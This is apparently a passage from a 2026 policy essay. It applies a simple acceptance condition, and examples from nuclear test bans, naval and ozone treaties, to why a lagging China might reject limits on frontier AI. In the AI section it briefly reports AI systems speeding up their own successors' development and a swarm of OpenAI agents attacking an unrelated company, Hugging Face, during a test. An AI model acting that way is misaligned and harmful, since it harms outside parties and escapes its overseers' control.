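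The evidence is too weak to show whether China carried out a small nuclear explosion in 2020, as Washington alleges. Washington had a motive for the accusation, since Trump had already said that the United States should test on equal terms with Russia and China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume testing. But China also has a possible motive for testing, if the Pentagon is right that it is developing new low-yield warheads. If China did carry out the explosion, it broke its moratorium and did what it had asked negotiators to forbid in 1994.

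An inspection might have settled the matter soon after the event, but nobody can order one until the treaty is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Two weeks later, according to The Independent, Sha Zukang said that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would make it easier. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

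China marked the thirtieth anniversary of its moratorium at a Foreign Ministry press conference. Answering a question from a Chinese newspaper, the spokeswoman said that China had honoured its commitment for thirty years, supported the treaty's early entry into force and was preparing to carry it out at home (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026*, 2026). She gave no date for ratification and did not mention the American accusations.

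Washington continued to press China in September 2026, when American negotiators asked it to explain both the alleged tests and its growing arsenal, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Life.ru (2026), a Russian news site. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, as The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment directly to the charge against China. The results may help analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal, although they still have a recording of it from only one station.

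## What makes an agreement acceptable to a state that is behind

China refused to sign a partial test ban in 1963 but signed a complete one in 1996. There is little sign that its leaders changed their minds about nuclear war in between. A government can make both choices for the same reasons, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### The acceptance condition

A rising power is a state that is behind its rivals in some capability and expects to catch up if nothing stops it. Suppose its rivals ask it to accept a limit on that capability, on the ground that going without one endangers everybody. It joins if

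*r* × *L* + *O* + *C* > *F*

where:

- *r* is how far the risk of catastrophe falls because this one state joins
- *L* is what the state would lose in the catastrophe
- *O* is the cost of being seen to refuse, which can run from bad publicity to sanctions or an air raid
- *C* is any compensation for joining
- *F* is the value of the catching-up it gives up, less what the catching-up would have cost

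The table works this through with invented numbers. *C* is zero throughout.

| Situation | *r* | *L* | *O* | *F* | *r* × *L* + *O* + *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, and its signature matters little | 0.5% | 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 9 | Refuses |
| The same, but it expects half the loss | 0.5% | 500 | 4 | 20 | 6.5 | Refuses |
| The same state once it has caught up | 0.5% | 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 9 | Joins |
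| Behind, but its signature matters more | 2% | 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 24 | Joins |
| The same, but it expects half the loss | 2% | 500 | 4 | 20 | 14 | Refuses |

Rearranging the condition shows that the state joins only if *L* exceeds (*F* − *O* − *C*) / *r*. In the first row that threshold is 16 / 0.005, or 3,200, more than three times the loss the state expects, so it refuses whether it expects to lose everything or half of everything. When *r* is 2%, the threshold drops to 800, between the two estimates of the loss, and the decision depends on the state's beliefs about survival. Once the state has caught up, the cost of refusing is higher than the value of carrying on, so it would join even if it thought the catastrophe impossible.

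If *r* was small for China in 1963, the dispute over whether half of mankind would survive a nuclear war had little bearing on its decision. Moscow could have won that dispute and still failed to get China's signature. *r* was arguably small, because the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the weapons and a Chinese promise not to test would hardly have changed the odds of a war between them. Moscow's warning that other states would follow China in building a bomb was a serious argument for a larger *r*, but describing the horrors of nuclear war does not support that argument.

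No nuclear power has reasoned about its own weapons as if extinction were an infinite loss, with any reduction in the risk, however small, outweighing anything a state could gain by catching up. By the same reasoning, a government would have to surrender whenever surrender made war slightly less likely.

It also assumes that *r* is positive. China claimed that the 1963 treaty increased the threat of war. For a government that believes this, *r* is negative, and a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to refuse.

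Once a state has acted, anyone can choose numbers that fit its decision, so the condition is more useful as a list of things to check. Between 1963 and 1996, *F* fell because China had carried out 45 tests, and *O* rose because the other nuclear powers had stopped testing. Both changes favoured signing, so China's signature in 1996 does not by itself show which mattered more.

### Staying out and still gaining

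A state can refuse an agreement and still benefit when others keep it. Suppose that the other states' restraint cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3%. With *L* at 1,000, this is worth 30 to the rising power whether it joins or not. Taking the other values from the first row of the table, it ends up with:

- 20 if nobody makes an agreement, since it is free to catch up
- 35 if it joins, which is 30 from the others' restraint and 5 from its own
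- 46 if the others go ahead without it, which is 30 plus 20, less 4 for being seen to refuse

A state that is behind therefore does best when other states join the agreement and it stays out. China and France were both in this position after 1963. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health because the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, but China and France continued atmospheric testing for years.

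The sponsors could discourage this by threatening to leave the agreement if anyone refused. The rising power's choice would then decide whether the agreement survived, so *r* would rise to 3.5% and the left side of the condition would come to 39, well above 20. But the threat has to be believable, and the sponsors would lose their own gains from the agreement if they left.

American officials went through this reasoning in July 1963. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, George Ball, the under secretary of state, advised that the Soviet Union would be unlikely to withdraw if France tested after the signing, because it wanted to keep the bomb from China and Germany and to turn opinion against Beijing. He wrote that the "rotten eggs would fall, with considerable precision, on France". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, the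 White House decided the next day that the United States would not leave merely because China refused to sign, but would reconsider if a Chinese test looked imminent. All three sponsors stayed in the treaty after China tested.

That left the sponsors with *O*, which the French took seriously enough to prepare for. On 7 October 1963, after France had adopted a programme of tests in the Pacific, the French Foreign Ministry (1963) sent all its diplomatic posts a circular on nuclear policy because it expected a campaign against the tests.

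Most of the treaty's signatories did not face this choice. Time's *France* reported President de Gaulle's remark that many states had agreed because they lacked the means to test. "It's a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel," he said. These states' *F* was close to zero, so the wish to avoid criticism was reason enough to sign.

### Promises that are hard to keep

The value of catching up depends partly on what rivals might do with their lead. Political scientists have studied this problem in the extreme case where the alternative to a bargain is war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war costs both sides something, there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He finds two main reasons why sensible governments fail to reach one. They have an incentive to misrepresent what they know about their own strength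 and resolve, and they cannot commit to keeping a bargain once it no longer suits them.

A state that is growing stronger would like to promise its declining rival that it will not demand more later than it does now. Nobody can enforce that promise, so the rival expects larger demands later. In Fearon's account, the rival may attack early even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later.

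Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Suppose that a war destroys a share *d* of everything in dispute and the winner takes the rest. The rising state would win with probability *p* today and *p* + *D* tomorrow. By fighting now, its rival can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If it waits, it must leave the rising state at least as much as that state could then win by fighting, and so keeps at most 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*). When both sides care enough about the future for today's gains to matter little, the rival prefers war if

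*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 70%, fighting now is worth 0.48 to its rival and waiting is worth 0.44. If the chance rose only to 60%, waiting would be worth 0.52 and the rival would not fight. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to cause one. This is one reason to expect nuclear powers not to start preventive wars against each other. A raid on a country that has no bomb yet looks much less destructive, which fits the American interest in bombing China's nuclear plants before its first test, although a raid is more limited than the all-or-nothing war in the model.

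The same difficulty arises for a rising power that is asked to stop. Fearon and Powell both discuss bargains over sources of strength, where a concession today weakens a state's position in later bargaining. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wished to avoid. Signing in 1963 would not have required China to give up territory, but it would have kept China weaker for longer, and the nuclear powers had no way to guarantee that they would not exploit this. China's *F* therefore included whatever it thought they might later extract.

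It also matters how far a single concession shifts the balance of power. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that two sides can keep trading concessions without fighting if each one shifts the balance only slightly. The danger comes when one concession shifts it sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. A first nuclear bomb is plausibly a shift of this kind. In 1963 the sponsors asked China to give up testing fifteen months before it had a bomb. By the time negotiators asked it to stop in 1996, China had already tested 45 times, so forgoing another test was probably a much smaller concession.

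Fearon also argues that a rising state can gain by giving up or restricting some of its new strength if its growth might otherwise provoke an attack. This fear of attack belongs in *O* in the acceptance condition. It could have led China to sign only if Beijing had thought an attack likely and had expected a signature to prevent it.

### Compensation: the American offer to France

In the first row of the table, the rising power would be 11 worse off if it joined, so compensation worth more than 11 should persuade it to join. The United States tried compensation with France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960 and still had no hydrogen bomb.

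In June 1963, before the Moscow talks opened, Kennedy had his ambassador in Paris, Charles Bohlen, tell the French that a test ban would have to "take account of the needs of France" if they were to join it, according to U.S. State Department records. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, which reached the French president's palace on 25 July, Kennedy admitted that joining would end France's use of "one means of acquiring information relevant to nuclear weapons". The United States was willing to "explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the three forbidden environments unnecessary. On its face, this compensation was well designed, because it would have replaced what France gave up.

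The letter was vague on purpose. Bohlen worried about its "fuzziness" and wanted the wording tightened, in case the Americans turned out to be offering less than the French expected. Kennedy and his advisers left it unchanged.

They had not settled what to ask for in return. Ball opposed making an offer, though he listed the arguments for one: nothing else would persuade de Gaulle, France had been working on its bomb since 1955, and Washington had already helped Britain. He wrote that de Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons he could use when France and America disagreed, so helping him would give him the power to frustrate American policy. If Kennedy insisted on an offer, Ball thought he should at least require France to assign its force to NATO, as Britain had agreed to do with its Polaris missiles.

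Ball was also concerned about everyone else who would hear of the offer:

- China would press Moscow for the same help, which would defeat a main purpose of the treaty.
- West Germany, asked to sign away its own chance of a bomb, would resent the favour to France.
- Other allies would conclude that the way to get something from Washington was to be difficult.
- China could say that white nations shared the bomb only with each other.

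Ball disliked the French force on any terms, so he had good reason to raise many objections. But his objections point to a problem that the acceptance condition does not account for. Compensating one state gives others a reason to hold out, and it gives states that signed without compensation a grievance.

De Gaulle refused in public on 29 July. He said the treaty "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us", and that France would not accept arrangements made "above her head", according to Time's *Cold War*. He said that if France gave up its force, its security and independence would no longer belong to it. Like Zhou Enlai four days later, he proposed a conference on more radical disarmament. Three days after the refusal, Kennedy called France a nuclear power and hinted at nuclear help if it co-operated in NATO's nuclear defence. By then, NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear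 Assistance To France* reported, Paris had given no answer beyond de Gaulle's press conference. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, a memorandum of 8 August, Ball (1963) told Kennedy that de Gaulle would take American help only without political conditions.

The offer failed because of those conditions. France was testing to build a nuclear force that no other country controlled, and the Americans wanted a say over that force in exchange for the data. France later got secret American help anyway, though it had still not joined the 1963 treaty. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* traces this help to President Nixon, who worried less than his predecessors about the spread of nuclear weapons.

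Compensation for China would have had to take another form. Khrushchev in effect named the terms when he advised Harriman about Taiwan, recognition and the United Nations seat. Washington did not meet those terms in 1963, and nobody knows whether they would have been enough.

### Unequal duties and promises: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly treats its members unequally. States other than the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to give up the bomb and accept inspections. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

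India had helped to start the negotiations but rejected the resulting treaty. It wanted the nuclear powers to stop producing weapons and begin cutting their arsenals under the same agreement, and it wanted protection for states without the bomb. With a hostile, nuclear-armed China next door, India had a high *F*, and an undated promise of disarmament did little to offset it. India never signed the treaty and later built nuclear weapons.

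The bargain worked for most other countries, and about 190 states now belong to the treaty. Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme before joining, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Many members had never wanted nuclear weapons, so their *F* was low. Unlike the 1963 ban, the treaty also offered them assurance about their neighbours. If two rivals will each forgo nuclear weapons only as long as the other does, one signing leads the other to sign, so *r* is larger than it looks for either of them alone. This did not help India, because China, the neighbour it worried about most, was already one of the nuclear powers the treaty permitted.

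India's doubts about the promise were reasonable, since none of the five recognised powers has disarmed. India also benefited from refusing. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on trade with states outside the treaty, which gave it part of the treaty's compensation without the duties.

### Fixed ratios: the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. The Americans and the British could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Japan formally accepted an inferior position, with 60% of the American tonnage. Its navy had asked for 70%, which its planners thought was the minimum for defending home waters.

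Japan accepted the 1922 naval treaty because it expected to do worse without one. The navy was taking close to a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, saw that the United States could outbuild Japan. Powell points out that many models of war leave out the cost of maintaining arms. After subtracting that cost, an unlimited arms race had little value for Japan, and perhaps negative value. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, so a smaller Japanese fleet would be more effective near home.

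The Americans also had information that Fearon's negotiators normally lack. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the Japanese delegation had permission to settle for 60%, so the American negotiators held out for that figure.

The limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936. The five navies competed in cruisers, because the treaty restricted the size of each cruiser but not the number. When a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers in 1930, Japanese officers who had opposed the ratio from the start accused the government of betraying the navy. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of the wound the following year. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded parity and walked out of the next conference when the other powers refused.

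A fixed ratio suits a state that fears falling further behind, but not one that thinks it could catch up. By the 1930s, after years in which the Americans had built fewer ships than they were allowed, many Japanese officers thought Japan could catch up. China has never said what nuclear ratio it would accept, and its position is closer to Japan's in 1934, when Japan renounced the naval limits, than in 1922, when Japan accepted them.

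### Delay and money: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. China and India used very little of these chemicals per person, but they expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because the delay would not make the substitutes, which Western companies controlled, any cheaper.

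In London in 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set it at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996, and developing countries had to do so by 2010. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about mid-century. In 2018 researchers found an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

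Almost every term in the acceptance condition favoured this agreement. *r* was high because China and India had growing economies that could have undone everyone else's cuts, which gave them the leverage to ask for money. The delay lowered *F* and the fund supplied *C*. A ban on trading the chemicals with non-members raised *O* and made it harder to gain by staying out.

CFCs are still an easy case compared with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up CFCs lost money, so payments could make up the loss, and other countries could not use their remaining CFCs to threaten it in the meantime.

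### Limits on use: the Geneva Protocol

An agreement can also restrict how states use their weapons without limiting which weapons they can have or develop. China's no-first-use proposal did this. The 1963 treaty did nearly the opposite, because it restricted testing and the Americans did not want it to restrict use in war. At the White House meeting on 23 July, Ball worried that the words "any other nuclear explosion" in the draft might seem to forbid such use. Rusk thought this far-fetched, but the Americans drafted instructions for Harriman to tell the Soviets that the ban did not apply to self-defence.

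A state that is behind has a very low *F* under a limit on use. The effect of such a limit on the danger is less certain. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but let states make and store them, and many joined on condition that they could reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain held large stocks of gas but did not use it on each other's armies or cities. Italy, a party to the protocol, used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used it in China. Iraq, also a party, used it against Iran in the 1980s.

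The victims in those three wars could not retaliate in kind when the attacks began. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the protocol to restrain Germany and Britain. If so, a limit on use protects a weak state least when it cannot yet retaliate, which gives it another reason to build the weapon.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition treats a state as one person weighing gains and losses. Fearon makes the same simplification and admits that leaders often enjoy the gains of a policy while others bear the losses. Powell describes domestic factions that cannot trust one another to share the gains from a settlement, and so end up in a foreign conflict that a united government would have avoided. In Japan, *F* was far higher for the admirals than for the finance ministry, and the treaty lasted while the ministry's view prevailed. China's weapons scientists and diplomats disagreed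 in the same way in the 1990s.

Status is harder to fit in. One could add it to *F*, since Chen Yi called nuclear weapons the mark of a first-class power. But the value of an offer can also depend on how others make it, and a proud government may prefer an agreement it helped to write even if the terms are worse. De Gaulle objected to an agreement that other governments had drafted without him, and help on American terms would have confirmed the dependence he wanted to escape.

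The condition also treats promised compensation as if the state already had it. A government that sees only an even chance of receiving the compensation will value it at half, so the state in the first row of the table would need a promise worth more than 22 to make up its shortfall of 11. Powell's analysis suggests that such doubts are often justified. A state cannot credibly promise to hand over so much later that it would be better off fighting, and if the agreement makes it stronger, the most it can credibly promise shrinks. China had experienced this itself when Moscow promised it a model bomb and never sent it.

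The negotiators in London in 1990 allowed for such doubts. Under the amended Montreal Protocol, a developing country that does not receive the money or technology it needs can tell the other members that it cannot comply. They must then decide what to do, and until they do, they may not take action against the country for falling behind.

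## The same objection in agreements on advanced AI

Researchers and company leaders have begun to propose limits on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. They argue that developers could lose control of systems more capable than people, and that everyone might then die, whichever country built them. This appeal to shared survival comes when the United States leads in AI, China is second and most other countries are far behind. China could reply that such a limit would keep it behind. The strength of that reply would depend on what the limit covers and whether China can buy chips.

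### Caps, slowdowns and draft treaties

Treaty drafts usually limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could find and monitor. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

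Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a fuller version. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their agreement would work like this:

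- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring.
- Governments would forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.
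- The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful states might join later.

The cap would stop the leading companies of both countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120b, from the American company OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But part of the lead would survive because people could keep using existing models. An American company could go on running a model that no Chinese company was allowed to match. The sponsors of the 1963 treaty similarly kept their test data. That treaty also allowed underground testing, though, and the MIRI draft tries to leave no equivalent.

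The cap would also become less restrictive over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 under the cap by the spring of 2026, about fifteen months after R1 came out. A state that signs late therefore keeps more of what it has learned, which rewards delay.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a much milder request, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge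 US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Their request mentions neither China nor chips. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped to collect signatures, but it leaves open whether China would help to design the tools or only have to accept them.

Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, was more specific that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, an unrelated company, during a test. He proposes three steps:

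1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to bar the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

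Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, describes the most concrete of his proposed limits. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones. The government could also block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching safeguards.

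| Proposal | Limit | Part for China | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None yet, only the tools for one | Not specified | Not mentioned in the request |
| Amodei's two essays | Slower progress, with waiting periods | Coordination as a third step | No powerful chips for China |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Joint head of the agreement | Controls aimed mainly at states that stay out |

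### Beijing's answer

Chinese newspapers responded to the September essay within two days, in language close to China's in 1963. *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*, accused Amodei of using "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The editorial's main charge, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), was that he wanted to strangle Chinese development before negotiating a slowdown.

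*Global Times* is shriller than the Chinese government, so its editorials are a poor guide to what Beijing would sign. But the government has used the word "monopoly" too. When American officials accused Chinese companies of improper distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), Beijing called distillation common practice and said Washington wanted a monopoly on AI.

The charge about the order of the steps is a fair reading of Amodei's text. He says that the steps need not come strictly in sequence, but he wants the chip controls now and treats coordination with China as something to attempt. He argues that the controls make caution possible, because American companies can slow down without being overtaken only if they are well ahead of China. Anthropic had argued earlier, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that tighter controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" and that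 such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

A larger lead would give an American company more time, but it is much less clear that it would make China more willing to agree. A government that has just lost access to chips has more reason to suspect the next proposal. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favour American pressure, but they think China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They would threaten to restrict trade to obtain an agreement that binds both countries.

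*China Daily*, another state newspaper, objected to how the companies' plan was drafted, comparing it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. De Gaulle made a similar objection in 1963 to arrangements made without consulting France. *China Daily* also called for cooperation wherever neither country could manage the consequences alone, and welcomed the planned talks between the two governments.

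Some of the Chinese criticism would apply to any American policy. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (*Global Times*), reports the view of Chinese experts that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who refuse both aim to contain China. If slowing down and speeding up are both containment, no American decision could be evidence against the charge.

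China's official documents use calmer language. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which was plainly a complaint about American chip controls. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The premier, Li Qiang, warned there that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

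Much of the Action Plan is about spreading the technology. It calls for more computing infrastructure, open-source sharing and help for developing countries, as well as risk assessment, safety testing and different rules for different levels of risk. Neither document proposes a limit on training. China would give up little under the programme, which appeals to the countries with the least AI, much as Zhou Enlai's 1963 plan appealed to countries without the bomb. Unlike Zhou, who asked the nuclear powers to disarm, China is now asking the leaders in AI to share their technology.

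China's government does not play down the danger as Mao did. In the 2023 initiative it said that AI must always remain under human control, and Chinese standards and internet regulators have since warned that AI may escape that control, according to Tom's Hardware. Prominent Chinese scientists went further in a 2023 joint statement with Western colleagues, warning that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). Even the angry *Global Times* editorial argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control. So Beijing accepts the premise of the survival argument, at least in public, but disputes who should write the rules.

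### The dialogue since September 2026

Trump and Xi set up a government channel on AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. The two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and open a line for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China called them an AI dialogue.

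Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, explained the aims in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. He said the two countries would keep competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

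Six days later his government tightened the chip controls with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Bessent said the two presidents agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, saying Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human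 control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but he did not say what they were.

The military understanding limits use, as China's no-first-use pledge does, and a state that is behind gives up almost nothing by accepting it. It extends the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing the two governments announced in Shenzhen limits what either country's companies may train.

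EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. In 1963 the leading governments appealed to survival and China resisted, whereas in 2026 the president of the leading country is resisting proposals that come from companies, their employees and private researchers. China has therefore not had to say whether it would sign an agreement.

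### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend on whether one compares models or chips. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. NDTV reported in September 2026 that China had continuously narrowed the gap, with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot offering models that often cost a fraction of the price of American ones.

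The gap in chips is wider. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said Nvidia's H200, the best American chip of the previous generation, was six times better than the best chip China could then get. He expected China to take at least two years to make one as good. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said Chinese chips were falling further behind, largely because of export controls. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind". Most people who give such figures want the controls to continue and see the gap as proof that they work.

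These figures do not show how far behind China would be if an agreement took effect. Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, which American companies have been using internally, so the true gap may be larger. If Chinese companies train their models partly on American models' answers, a practice called distillation, they can stay close behind as long as American companies keep releasing models, but they may fall further behind if the releases stop.

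An agreement that froze every country's models at their present ability would keep China about six months behind, while one that froze every country's stock of chips at its present size would keep China years behind in the capacity to build and run models. The MIRI cap would treat new Chinese and American models alike, but the country with more chips could still run more copies of its existing models. Equal rules on training would therefore benefit China less than they first appear to.

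Amodei's waiting period shows why a short lead worries the company ahead. Suppose a rival is 180 days behind and advances at the same speed. If the leader loses 90 days after each new model, its lead is gone after two waiting periods, or after three if it loses 60 days each time. This overstates the loss, because the company could continue its research with older models. Still, a company a few months ahead would find it hard to wait unless its rivals also waited or could not advance. Amodei would like both, but he can ask Washington today for chip controls to hold rivals back.

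### Where the comparison with 1963 holds

China's complaint is better founded against chip controls than it was against the 1963 treaty. China could stay out of the treaty by refusing to sign, but the United States and its allies can withhold chips whether China agrees or not. Bessent says that the H200 is still the most advanced American chip China may buy. Trump suggested in November that China might get the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. A policy of always selling China the previous generation would come close to freezing its disadvantage.

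The intention to preserve an American lead is also public this time, whereas historians had to wait decades for the documents on Kennedy's motives. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, described advanced chips and the tools to make them as the most important thing Washington could control to stop China from closing the gap. Amodei openly wants a slower race in which the United States keeps its lead.

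However, China can now retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles, drones and many other products, and has restricted their export before. Asia Society writes that this has turned export controls into a "two-way leverage contest". American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent connects with China's effort to build its own chips. If that effort succeeds, the controls will have hastened the independence they were meant to prevent.

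China, which did not take part in the 1963 talks, would also help run the agreement under the MIRI draft. Many other states are now closer to China's old position. Under the November chip rule, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States. Those countries are not accused of building dangerous AI, but they may end up renting computing power from American companies within their own borders.

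The MIRI draft would be harder on them, because two governments would write and amend the rules. States that stayed outside would face export controls, then sanctions and, if they tried to build superintelligence, any other measure that might disrupt the attempt. India objected to a similar division in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues would compensate reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but those states would depend on the powers that provided both.

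The Toda Peace Institute makes a related criticism of Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. It argues that a failure to control AI would affect members and non-members alike, and that a closed group would struggle to verify compliance and gain legitimacy. The verification point is stronger, since outsiders have little reason to admit inspectors from a group they cannot join. But a small group can start before the whole world agrees, and only a few companies are near the frontier of AI development.

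### Where it misleads

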